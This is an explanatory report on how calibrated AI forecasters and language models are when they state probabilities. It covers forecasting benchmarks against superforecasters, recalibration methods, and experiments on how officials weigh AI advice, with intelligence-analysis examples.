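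Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability each of 11 expressions conveyed. All the models kept the expected order from "impossible" to "certain". But except for those two words and "even chance", they tended to assign higher probabilities than people do. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people.

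A similar shift affects "unlikely". People's average values for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, so people place "unlikely" further from 50% than "likely". The models' values add up to about 96%, so the two distances are closer to equal.

This difference could push confidence either way, depending on who is reading. If a model converts an analyst's "possible" into a number, it may turn a chance below 50% into one slightly above. If a model writes "possible" to mean 51%, a human reader may take it as 37%. Earlier research by Belem and colleagues, which Petridis and colleagues describe, also found that models assign a higher probability to the same phrase when they think the statement is true, and do so much more than people do. A model that already agrees with an analyst could therefore read too much certainty into her report.

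When asked what a word means, a model may give a number that doesn't match how often it is right when it uses that word. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled the numerical values people give to 115 expressions and used them to score the certainty of answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. In seven of eight tests, the scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance. But on a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o's more confident wording accompanied right answers less often than chance would predict.

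Duan and colleagues then worked out a separate value for each expression from how often the answers containing it were correct, much as one might check an analyst's "likely" against her record. This made the words a better guide to which answers to trust. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) instead describes training models to choose hedges that match their confidence, based on how people interpret those hedges.

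### When a summary drops the hedge

A model that summarises a report can also change how certain the report's claims sound by leaving out qualifications. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models broadened the findings even when told to be accurate. Three of them, including ChatGPT-4o, did so in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation that summaries written by people had.

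A typical change was to turn a past-tense result about the people in one study into a general claim in the present tense. That resembles turning "may" into "is", but it is not quite the same, and scientific papers differ from intelligence reports. The models tested are also older than those now in use. The study gives good reason to check AI summaries for missing hedges, but it doesn't estimate how often they drop words such as "probably" from an intelligence assessment.

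In January 2025 the CIA stated, with low confidence, that a research-related origin of the COVID-19 pandemic was "more likely than a natural origin". CBS News reported that the assessment was not based on new intelligence. According to Fortune (2025), low confidence suggests that the evidence is "deficient, inconclusive or contradictory".

HealthDay's *CIA Now Backs Lab Leak Theory for COVID-19, but Confidence Remains Low* (2025) called a laboratory leak "the likely origin" but kept the low confidence rating. The Daily Mail went further, with a headline that said the virus "DID come from Chinese lab", which fact-checkers at Science Feedback judged a misrepresentation. The two outlets may not have copied each other, but their versions show how a judgment can come to sound more certain in two steps.

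The CIA gave no percentage, so suppose its analysts put the chance at 55% and were well calibrated. A typical reader takes "likely" to mean about 69%, and "did" expresses certainty.

| Wording | Probability a reader might take from it | Confidence gap | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "More likely than a natural origin" | 55% | 0 points | 0.25 |
| "The likely origin" | 69% | 14 points | 0.27 |
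| "Did come from" a laboratory | 100% | 45 points | 0.45 |

A government that would impose sanctions only if it were at least 65% sure would not act on the original wording but would act on the first rewording, although the evidence still supported only 55%.

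## Whether AI forecasts are themselves overconfident

The best AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best human forecasters, at least on the questions in public tests. They could still be overconfident, because even an accurate forecaster can be more certain than its record justifies. In calibration tests, models that saw only the text of a question were mostly too confident, while one system that could search the news was too cautious.

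### Accuracy on ForecastBench

ForecastBench is a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a tested record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The institute had earlier extrapolated that parity would arrive around November 2026.

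Half the questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices and counts of armed clashes. The other half are "market questions" from forecasting sites and prediction markets. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price implies a probability.

Competitors may use search tools and combine several models. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model produce the final probability. It ranked above the median superforecaster on market questions, which often call for judgment about one-off events. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

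"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker finding than "equal". For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, so chance alone would often produce a difference at least that large between two equally accurate forecasters. For Google DeepMind's system it was 0.14. The institute says its results fit parity better than AI superiority.

The superforecasters' forecasts are also old, dating from 2024, and cover none of the questions the latest models answered. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty but acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in fall 2026.

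Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, argues in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the comparison also understates what people can do. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are a large part of their usual method. The company also objects that some questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are unlike those its clients ask. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports a worry that if enough AI systems take the test, one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

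### How much the market price contributes

Good Judgment's most serious objection is that some systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows competitors the market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with those prices.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the price they had been shown. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the unchanged price would have. None demonstrably beat the price after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each appeared to beat the price when tested alone. Access to the prices does not by itself explain why Cassi's system kept up with the superforecasters, because they had seen the prices too.

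Prices made a much larger difference to the institute's baseline models, which lack the tools of the leading entries. These models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and higher is better. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

Few intelligence questions have a market price, so it matters whether a system can forecast well without one. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that runs ten separate forecasts, each with its own news searches, and then reconciles them. On 76 ForecastBench market questions, a model with search but no market price had a Brier score of 0.085, better than the market price alone, which scored 0.096 (lower is better). With neither search nor the price, the model scored 0.116.

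The system did less well on 1,610 harder questions about politics, economics and technology, which Alur and colleagues chose for their relevance to policymakers and executives. It scored 0.126, against 0.111 for the market price. According to Dominus, half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so matching the market there is weak evidence of how the system would do on questions whose outcome is still in real doubt.

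### Live contests on Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids relying on an old baseline by having people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

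Four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, so the best systems' results are a poor guide to how well an ordinary one will perform for an institution.

Results in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, are similar. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the top two places in spring 2026 and an AI system came third. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that by 20 August a bot was leading the summer cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with one of the competing AI companies, but the standings are public. A season has about 50 questions, so luck has a large effect on who comes first.

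### Three tests of calibration

These contests do not show whether the AI systems were overconfident, because they score accuracy and calibration together. Three other tests measured calibration separately.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a set of questions from the US prediction market Kalshi. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, each answered 300 of them. The events were decided after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the outcomes. For each question, the models saw only its text and the rules for settling it.

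All five models were overconfident. They were right on 64% to 69% of the questions, while their average confidence ranged from 74% to 82%. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by about 5 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 15 for GPT-5.2 and 16 for Qwen3, the widest gap of the five. When their confidence was above 90%, the models were wrong 15% to 32% of the time.

Nel also concludes that extra reasoning makes calibration worse, because GPT-5.2, which reasoned at great length, had by far the largest calibration error. Its stated probabilities differed from actual frequencies by an average of 40 points, compared with 12 for Claude Opus 4.5. But GPT-5.2 seems to have misread the prompt, which asked for the probability that the outcome would be "yes", even if the model's own answer was "no". It apparently gave its confidence in whichever answer it chose instead. Only one of its 300 probabilities was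 below 50%. Yet it answered 65% of the questions correctly when "yes" was the correct answer to only 40% of them, so it must often have answered "no".

That mistake can greatly worsen a model's Brier score. Suppose a model is 95% sure that the answer is "no" and writes 95 instead of 5. If it is right, its score on that question is 0.9025 instead of 0.0025. The confidence gaps above avoid this problem because they use the model's confidence in the answer it favoured. They support the finding that the models were overconfident, but not the claim that more reasoning made them worse.

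The second test, Prophet Arena, also took its questions from Kalshi but reached a much more favourable result. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 1,367 events. The five highlighted models had calibration errors of between 4 and 7 points, compared with 7 points for the market's own prices. Most of the models gave less extreme probabilities than the market, even when traders were almost certain of the outcome.

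A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. Someone who answered 40% to every question would be perfectly calibrated if 40% of the questions resolved "yes". The five models' Brier scores ranged from 0.184 to 0.219, and the market's was 0.187, so at best the models were about as accurate as the prices they had seen.

The third test used questions with known answers instead of forecasts. *Confidence Bench* (2026), by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them nearly unanswerable, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. One human volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and a minute for each.

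Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had Brier scores of 0.103, slightly better than the volunteer's 0.105, but the models' scores varied by more than that difference between runs. The models did well because they knew more answers. The volunteer was better calibrated, with a calibration error of 5 points, the lowest of all, compared with 7 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, a single volunteer's results are weak evidence about people in general.

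This test is better suited to measuring the effect of reasoning because it varied the reasoning effort of the same model. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, and was 0.121 at high effort.

### Why the results differ

| Test | Questions | What the models saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KalshiBench (Nel) | 300 forecasts | The question and its rules | Overconfident by 5 to 16 points |
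| Prophet Arena (Yang and colleagues) | 1,367 events, 76% of them sports | News and market prices | Calibration error of 4 to 7 points in five models, mostly more cautious than the market |
| ConfidenceBench (ffrench-Constant and colleagues) | 200 multiple-choice questions | The question | Calibration error of 7 to 34 points |
| AIA Forecaster (Alur and colleagues) | 498 forecasts | News from its own searches | Too cautious |

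The two Kalshi tests probably produced different results largely because the models had different information. A model that sees a market price can start from a number that is already fairly well calibrated, but if that price is cautious, the model's forecast may be too. In a Financial Times test that Good Judgment describes, an AI system forecasting US interest rates relied heavily on market prices and did about as well as the market. At one point before the September 2025 decision, it gave a rate cut less than a 90% chance, while superforecasters stayed at 100%. Rates were cut. One correct prediction does not show that 100% was justified, but the case shows how an advisor's level of confidence can come from its sources.

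Search also has a large effect. Alur and colleagues ran their system on live markets without showing it the prices. On the 64 markets that had been settled, its Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. Always forecasting 50% would have scored better, at 0.25, so without search the system's forecasts were far more certain than its knowledge supported. An agency that runs a model on a closed network, without access to current news, may be using it where overconfidence is worst.

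With search, the same system was underconfident instead, and its forecasts improved when Alur and colleagues pushed them away from 50%. They attribute this underconfidence to how developers train language models. Averaging ten forecasts may also contribute, as it does when a manager averages the opinions of analysts who hold different evidence.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 prediction-market questions without access to search or market prices. On events after the models' training data ended, the four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192 (lower is better), only slightly better than the 0.216 they would have got by always giving the overall frequency of "yes". But results varied widely by subject. On 34 geopolitical questions, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.229. That is too few questions to rank the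 two models, but the gap is a reason not to assume that an upgrade will be better at everything.

The same study found that different models tended to make large errors on the same events, especially events after their training data ended. An analyst who gets similar answers from three models therefore has less confirmation than three independent opinions would provide.

Newer models have since replaced those in all of these calibration tests, and the older results give no simple rule for predicting how well calibrated the new ones will be. In ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 had half the calibration error of Opus 4.5, but the recent Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the largest error of the 15 models, at 34 points.

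### How a model produces a stated probability

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token and selects one, usually with some randomness. If an analyst asks how likely a ceasefire is to hold, the model produces "70%" the same way it produces any other text. The number may follow from careful reasoning earlier in the answer, but nothing in this process ensures that events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time.

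The randomness also means the same question can get different answers. Alur and colleagues found that single forecasts were unstable, and that averaging ten of them improved the Brier score from 0.118 to 0.114. An official who asks only once can't see how much the answers vary.

Training can further distort the probabilities a model states. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This teaches it how likely a word is to come next, which is different from how likely an event is to happen. People often write "I'm 90% sure" without being right 90% of the time, and a model trained on their writing may learn to use the phrase the same way.

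Developers then usually adjust the model using people's ratings of its answers. Nel suggests that this makes models more confident, while Alur and colleagues suspect that it makes them hedge. Both are conjectures, and the effect may depend on whether raters prefer decisive or careful answers.

The evidence about what a stated probability measures is stronger. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered factual and exam questions and stated their confidence. They then saw their answers again and chose whether to give them to a user or say "I don't know" instead. Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, which suggests that it doesn't mainly measure the chance of being right.

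In four models that answered without extended reasoning, numerical confidence was a weak guide to whether an answer was right. When a right answer and a wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence between 51% and 68% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Confidence was generally much better at predicting which answers the model would stand by. Kumaran found the same pattern in four models that reason at length before answering.

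Kumaran also looked at the probabilities that the first four models computed internally for each possible answer. These distinguished right answers from wrong ones more reliably, succeeding between 62% and 80% of the time. Users of commercial systems often cannot see these probabilities, so they have to rely on the number in the text.

Asking a model whether it stands by its answer is therefore a weak check on its confidence. In one of the models, Gemma 4, changing internal activity linked to stated confidence also changed how often the model withheld its answers, which suggests that stated confidence and withholding have a common cause. If a model's stated confidence is 90% and it repeats that figure when challenged, the repetition is not independent evidence that the answer is right. The test questions did not involve forecasting, so the size of the effect may differ when a model predicts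 events.

### Correcting the probabilities

An institution with a record of an advisor's forecasts can correct its probabilities without retraining the model. The usual method, called Platt scaling, works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The correction is:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The number b makes forecasts more or less extreme. For example, a forecast of 90% has odds of 9 to 1 and log-odds of about 2.20. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, the log-odds are halved to 1.10, which corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. A b below 1 corrects an overconfident advisor by pulling its forecasts toward 50%, and a b above 1 corrects an underconfident one.

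The number a shifts every forecast in the same direction, which is useful if an advisor's probabilities for "yes" tend to be too high. With b = 1 and a = −0.69, the correction halves the odds, so a 60% forecast becomes 43%.

Alur and colleagues used a = 0 and b = 1.73 to move their system's cautious forecasts further from 50%. Mandel and Barnes's adjustment to the Canadian intelligence forecasts, which changed 75% to 90%, is the same formula with b = 2.

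| Original forecast | b = 0.5 (less extreme) | b = 1.73 (more extreme) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 55% | 67% |
| 75% | 63% | 87% |
| 90% | 75% | 98% |

An institution can find a and b by choosing the values that would have given the best score to past forecasts with known outcomes. It should then test those values on other forecasts, since a correction will always look good on the data used to choose it.

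The formula can make an advisor's average confidence match its accuracy, but it can't improve the advisor's knowledge. As long as b is positive, the formula preserves the ranking of forecasts from least to most likely. If wrong answers get nearly as much confidence as right ones, as in Kumaran's experiments, they still will after the correction. With a = 0, a forecast on the wrong side of 50% also stays there, and a b above 1 moves it further from 50%.

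### Rare crises

How much a correction improves forecasts depends on the questions used to fit it. Alur and colleagues fitted one correction to ForecastBench questions and another to a different collection, then scored both on ForecastBench. The first, fitted each time without the question being scored, improved the Brier score from 0.114 to 0.107. The second improved it only to 0.110, about half the gain, although both sets consisted of ordinary forecasting questions. Crises such as coups and surprise attacks are likely to differ much more from the routine questions that make up most of a forecasting record than these two sets differ from each other.

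The correction could even make overconfidence worse. Suppose an advisor is too cautious about routine questions, where news is plentiful, and its agency applies b = 1.73 to correct for this. In a sudden crisis, the advisor has little reliable information, and events it forecasts at 80% happen only 60% of the time. The correction raises the 80% forecast to 92%, so the gap between the forecast and how often the events happen grows from 20 points to 32.

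Low probabilities pose a different danger. If the advisor gives a surprise attack a 5% chance, the same correction reduces it to 0.6%. A government that would put its forces on alert at 2% would have acted on the original forecast but not on the corrected one. If 5% was right, the correction would leave its forces off alert when they should be on it.

Fitting a separate correction for crises would avoid this, but few institutions will have enough cases. Suppose an advisor has made 20 crisis forecasts with 90% confidence and 18 came true. That matches its stated confidence exactly, but an advisor that was right only 80% of the time would do at least that well about one time in five.

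An agency also can't simply add famous past crises to the test, because the model has probably read how they ended. More recent events are safer, but a model with search tools can find their outcomes and seem to have predicted them. Alur and colleagues told a search service to return nothing published after a given date in July 2024, and it still supplied a share price from July 2025. For one model they tested, 17% of searches leaked later information, affecting 57% of the questions.

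The public contests do not fill the gap, since they mostly cover events that will be settled within weeks or months. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI matches or beats top forecasters on such questions but treats its skill on other kinds of questions as an open problem. One kind is the conditional forecast, such as how likely a rival is to retaliate if a government imposes sanctions. Officials in a crisis need many such forecasts, but the forecasts are hard to score because the government takes only one of the options. If it does not impose sanctions, nobody learns whether the rival would have retaliated, so the forecast adds nothing to the advisor's record.

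## How much weight people give to advice

An AI advisor can change an official's confidence only if she gives its advice some weight. In experiments, people usually move about a third of the way toward an advisor's estimate, and further if the advisor sounds sure. But people who move further don't necessarily become less overconfident, because the same forecast can be a reason for either more or less certainty.

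### The judge-advisor experiment

Researchers usually measure the influence of advice with a judge-advisor experiment. A participant, called the judge, makes a first estimate. She then sees an advisor's estimate of the same quantity and gives a final estimate, which may or may not differ from her first. The formula is:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

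If an analyst estimates that a brigade has 60 working tanks, hears 90 from an AI advisor and settles on 70, she has moved a third of the way toward the advice, so she has given it a weight of 10/30, or 0.33. The weight would have been 0 if she had stayed at 60 and 1 if she had adopted 90.

The measure is unreliable when the first estimate and the advice are close together. An analyst who starts at 88 and hears 90 gets a weight of 0.5 for moving to 89 and −1 for moving to 86. For this reason, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, left out cases where the first estimate and the advice were less than five units apart. Researchers also commonly count any weight below 0 as 0, so people who moved away from the advice are recorded as having ignored it.

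An average weight of a third can mean that everyone moves a third of the way toward the advice, or that one person in three adopts it outright while the others ignore it. In the second case, those who adopt it also take on all of the advisor's overconfidence.

### Why a third is usually too little

People typically move their estimates 30% to 35% of the way toward advice, according to Logg, Minson and Moore's *Algorithm appreciation* (2019). When the advisor is a randomly chosen person, moving halfway would generally be more accurate, because two people's separate errors partly cancel out.

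A judge who moves too little toward an advisor's estimate loses more accuracy when the advisor is better. Suppose the two are equally accurate and their errors are independent and average zero. Moving halfway cuts the judge's expected squared error by 50%, and moving a third of the way cuts it by 44%, which is only slightly worse. But if the advisor's expected squared error is only a quarter of the judge's, she does best to move 80% of the way, which cuts her expected squared error by 80%. Moving a third of the way cuts it by only 53%.

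In an experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues gave some participants one random person's estimate and others the estimate of an algorithm that averaged 314 people's answers. Participants gave the person's estimate a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34. The best weights would have been about 0.5 for the person and 1 for the algorithm, so participants underweighted the algorithm more, even though they relied on it more.

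People discount advice partly because they overrate their own judgment. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, describes an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI recommendations they should have accepted. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, people who were less sure they could plan an event were more likely to request a language model's help. Overconfident officials may therefore be the hardest to correct, because they ask for less advice and give it less weight.

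### The pull of confident advisors

People generally follow advice more readily when the advisor expresses high confidence, according to a summary of earlier research in *Right, No Matter Why* (2023). This is sensible if confident advisors are right more often, but it can mislead people when an advisor is overconfident.

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people tried to identify cities from photographs. Participants chose one of three cities, saw an AI system's suggestion and its confidence, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence differed between groups.

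| AI's average confidence | Rate of adopting its advice | Gain in participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (well calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points |

The overconfident AI influenced participants the most, but they gained less from it than from the well-calibrated one because they followed more of its wrong suggestions. Only 26% of participants recognised the overconfidence.

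People give an advisor much less weight once they learn that the advisor is often wrong, but they seldom ignore the advice completely. *Right, No Matter Why* summarises numerical experiments in which people moved almost 50% of the way toward advice they considered perfect, about 30% toward average advice, and about 10% toward advice they considered bad.

### Whether people prefer advice from algorithms

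Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people give advice less weight when it comes from a machine. In Logg and colleagues' first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. They then all saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. Those who thought the number came from an algorithm gave the advice a weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 for those who thought it came from other people.

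Participants' confidence that they were within ten pounds of the right answer also depended on the label, rising by about 9 points after "algorithmic" advice and 4 points after "human" advice. The advice was nearly perfect, so the extra confidence may have been justified, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the label would have less effect if the advice were bad.

Logg and colleagues call this preference for advice from algorithms "algorithm appreciation". They found it again when people predicted the chart positions of songs and how attractive one stranger would find another. When they asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, the researchers on average expected people to prefer human advice.

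The experiment closest to intelligence work compared 301 online participants with 70 US national security professionals. Both groups guessed a man's weight and made three forecasts, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The online participants gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whatever its label.

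Logg and colleagues conclude that this resistance made the professionals less accurate. When the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, they forecast worse than the online participants. But the comparison uses only three forecasts, and the advice on one of them was badly wrong. It gave a 12% chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of 2016, and one did on 29 December. Across the three forecasts, the advice had an average Brier score of 0.34, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

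There is therefore stronger evidence that the professionals resisted advice than that resisting it hurt them. Officials who discount all advice are harder for an overconfident AI to mislead and for a well-calibrated one to correct.

### What people do after an algorithm errs

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people become less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In the first of their five studies, 361 people predicted how successful business students had been, using data from their applications. Some first made 15 practice forecasts and saw how well both they and a statistical model had done. Others saw only the model's results, only their own, or neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on the model's forecasts or their own for the next ten students.

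People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it was more accurate than they were. The same thing happened when people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers, where human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the studies, 83% of people who saw both the human and the model results saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that varied what people saw, even those who had seen the model do better chose it significantly less often than people who had not seen its results.

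Human mistakes lowered confidence less consistently. Seeing the model's results lowered people's confidence in it in all four of those studies, but seeing the human forecaster's results lowered confidence in the forecaster in only one.

These results are compatible with algorithm appreciation. The participants in *Algorithm appreciation* had not seen the algorithm fail, and those in *Algorithm Aversion* who had not seen the model fail either preferred it or were about evenly divided. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone a track record, 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate and 66% chose it over their own.

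People sometimes react less harshly to failure. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), people at first adopted investment advice from an algorithm about as often as advice from a human, but over several days they came to adopt the algorithm's advice more often. When the advice failed on the seventh day, adoption of both fell back to about where it had started, with the algorithm at 54% and the human at 56%.

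Abandoning an advisor after one visible mistake is a poor way to judge probabilistic forecasts. A perfectly calibrated advisor that makes ten independent forecasts at 90% has a 65% chance of being wrong at least once. An official who stops using it after that mistake loses a source that could have corrected her overconfidence.

### How the task and prior beliefs matter

Whether people favor or resist advice from algorithms depends on the task. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from consumer experiments with 76,142 people. On average, people were slightly averse to AI, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but this varied greatly with context. *In praise of computation* found people about evenly divided between a human and an algorithm. Learning something about the algorithm persuaded a significant number to switch to it, but many did not change their minds.

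A separate meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, described in MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, suggests that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and the task does not call for personal treatment. They tended to favour AI for sales forecasts, for example, but not for skin cancer diagnoses. Officials might therefore welcome an AI estimate of a rival country's missile production but resist an AI prediction of how that country's leader would respond to an insult.

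People can also prefer an advisor without acting on its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a donation with a language model or another person, or received no advice. They rated the model's advice more highly than the person's, but final donations did not differ between the three groups. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, advice did change people's forecasts, but its source made little difference: people gave it an average weight of 0.41 when it came from a personal AI and 0.44 when it came from a human expert.

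How much people revise an estimate after receiving advice depends partly on how sure they already were. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) had 377 people look at photographs of faces and estimate the chance that each person was over 21. ("DGP" stands for "data-generating process", which here means how the advice is produced.) An AI system then said the person was "more likely" over or under 21, and participants could revise their estimate.

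On average, participants shifted their estimates 7 percentage points toward the recommendation. They shifted most when it contradicted a belief they were nearly certain of, and hardly at all when it confirmed one. Participants who heard "over 21" and had already put the chance of that above about 62% did not change their estimates on average.

### An official at 90% and an AI advisor at 75%

Suppose an official puts the chance that a rival is preparing an attack at 90%, and an AI advisor puts it at 75%. If she treats the AI's forecast as a second opinion and averages the two, her estimate falls to 82.5%. If she gives the forecast a weight of one third, as people usually do with advice, her estimate falls to 85%.

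She could instead treat the forecast as new evidence. Suppose she and the AI both started from even odds before seeing any reports. Her 90% then implies that her evidence favours an attack by 9 to 1, and the AI's 75% implies that its evidence favours one by 3 to 1. If the two sets of evidence are independent, the odds multiply to 27 to 1, or 96.4%. The AI's forecast was lower than hers, but it still favoured an attack, so it raised her estimate. A government that would strike only above 95% would now strike, although neither forecast was that high.

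Multiplying the odds counts evidence twice if the official and the AI used the same reports. To avoid this, she must divide the product by the odds that the shared evidence supports on its own. If the shared reports favour an attack by 2 to 1, the combined odds are 27 ÷ 2, or 13.5 to 1, which is a probability of 93.1%. If she had already seen everything the AI saw, the shared odds are 3 to 1 and the result is 9 to 1, her original 90%.

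A known base rate has the same effect as shared evidence. If 75% of comparable crises led to an attack, and an official's 90% estimate of an attack already takes this into account, an AI estimate of 75% gives her no new information.

Now suppose she is overconfident, and events she calls 90% likely happen 75% of the time. Her evidence then favours an attack by only 3 to 1. If a well-calibrated AI reads the same reports and gives 75%, the correct probability is 75%. If it reaches 75% from independent evidence, the correct odds are 3 × 3, or 9 to 1, which is 90%.

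| What the official does | Final forecast | Gap if both used the same reports | Gap if the evidence was independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 90% | 15 points | 0 points |
| Averages | 82.5% | 7.5 points | −7.5 points |
| Multiplies the odds | 96.4% | 21.4 points | 6.4 points |

Averaging halves her overconfidence when the reports are shared, while multiplying makes it worse. If the evidence is independent, averaging leaves her underconfident, but multiplying still leaves her too sure because it doesn't correct her own 90%. An AI advisor inside an intelligence agency will probably draw on many of the reports its users have read, so the column for shared reports is likely to be closer to the truth. She therefore needs to know what the AI's forecast was based on to decide how to use it.

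In the experiment with faces, few participants seem to have multiplied, since the AI's agreement barely changed the confidence of people who were already fairly sure. But that AI gave no probabilities, so the result may not apply to an official who sees "75%".

Kovach and colleagues also describe a study in which radiologists judging X-rays gave an AI's assessments too little weight. But the best fit to their judgments was a model in which they ignored the overlap between the AI's information and their own, and so counted some evidence twice.

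The usual measure of advice-taking would miss the influence of advice on an official who combines two estimates by multiplying their odds. If the official starts at 90%, hears an advisor say 75%, and moves to 96.4%, the weight on the advice is −0.43. Researchers who set negative values to 0 would treat this as ignoring the advice, so an experiment could record no influence in the cases where advice had amplified overconfidence.

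### Learning to discount an overconfident AI

People can learn to discount an AI's confidence if they see often enough whether its answers were right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers had 200 people judge an AI's answers over 50 trials. In each trial, participants watched coloured dots for one second, then saw which colour the AI had picked as more numerous and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours were equally numerous, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue.

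The AI was right half the time in every group, and only the relationship between its confidence and its accuracy differed. The overconfident version typically showed about 88% confidence when right and 50% when wrong, so the best strategy was to accept only answers with confidence above about 75%. The reversed version was more confident when it was wrong.

| AI's confidence | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Correct judgments, last 10 trials |
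|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Participants with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. They finished about as accurate as those with the standard version. But 44% of the people given reversed confidence never learned to use it, defined as being right on no more than 60% of the last 20 trials. Fewer than 15% of people in the other groups did that poorly.

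Li and Steyvers explain the difference with a model of how people interpret an AI's confidence. The log-odds a person assigns to the AI being right are a + b × the log-odds of the confidence it displays, the same formula that can recalibrate an AI's forecasts. After each trial, the person adjusts a and b according to how far the outcome was from what they expected. Under this model, participants seem to have started with too much trust, believing that an AI showing 50% confidence would be right about 65% of the time.

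People adjusted to the overconfident AI by lowering a, their general trust, and raising b, their sensitivity to differences in its confidence. To adjust to the reversed AI, they needed a negative b, so they had to give up the assumption that a more confident advisor is more likely to be right. Those who failed to learn this ended with a b close to zero. They had stopped relying on the AI's confidence but had not learned to treat higher confidence as a sign that it was more likely to be wrong.

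This task was easier than judging a real language model. Except in the reversed group, the AI's right answers almost always had higher confidence than its wrong ones. Stated confidence was a much weaker guide to which answers were right in several of the language models Kumaran tested. Participants also made no estimates of their own, so the experiment did not test whether they would trust the AI over their own judgment.

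### When outcomes are rare, late or secret

The experiment took participants about nine minutes. An official who learned the outcome of one AI forecast a month would need more than four years to see 50 outcomes, and by then her agency would probably have replaced the model. Li and Steyvers warn that learning would probably be harder if feedback came late or not at all.

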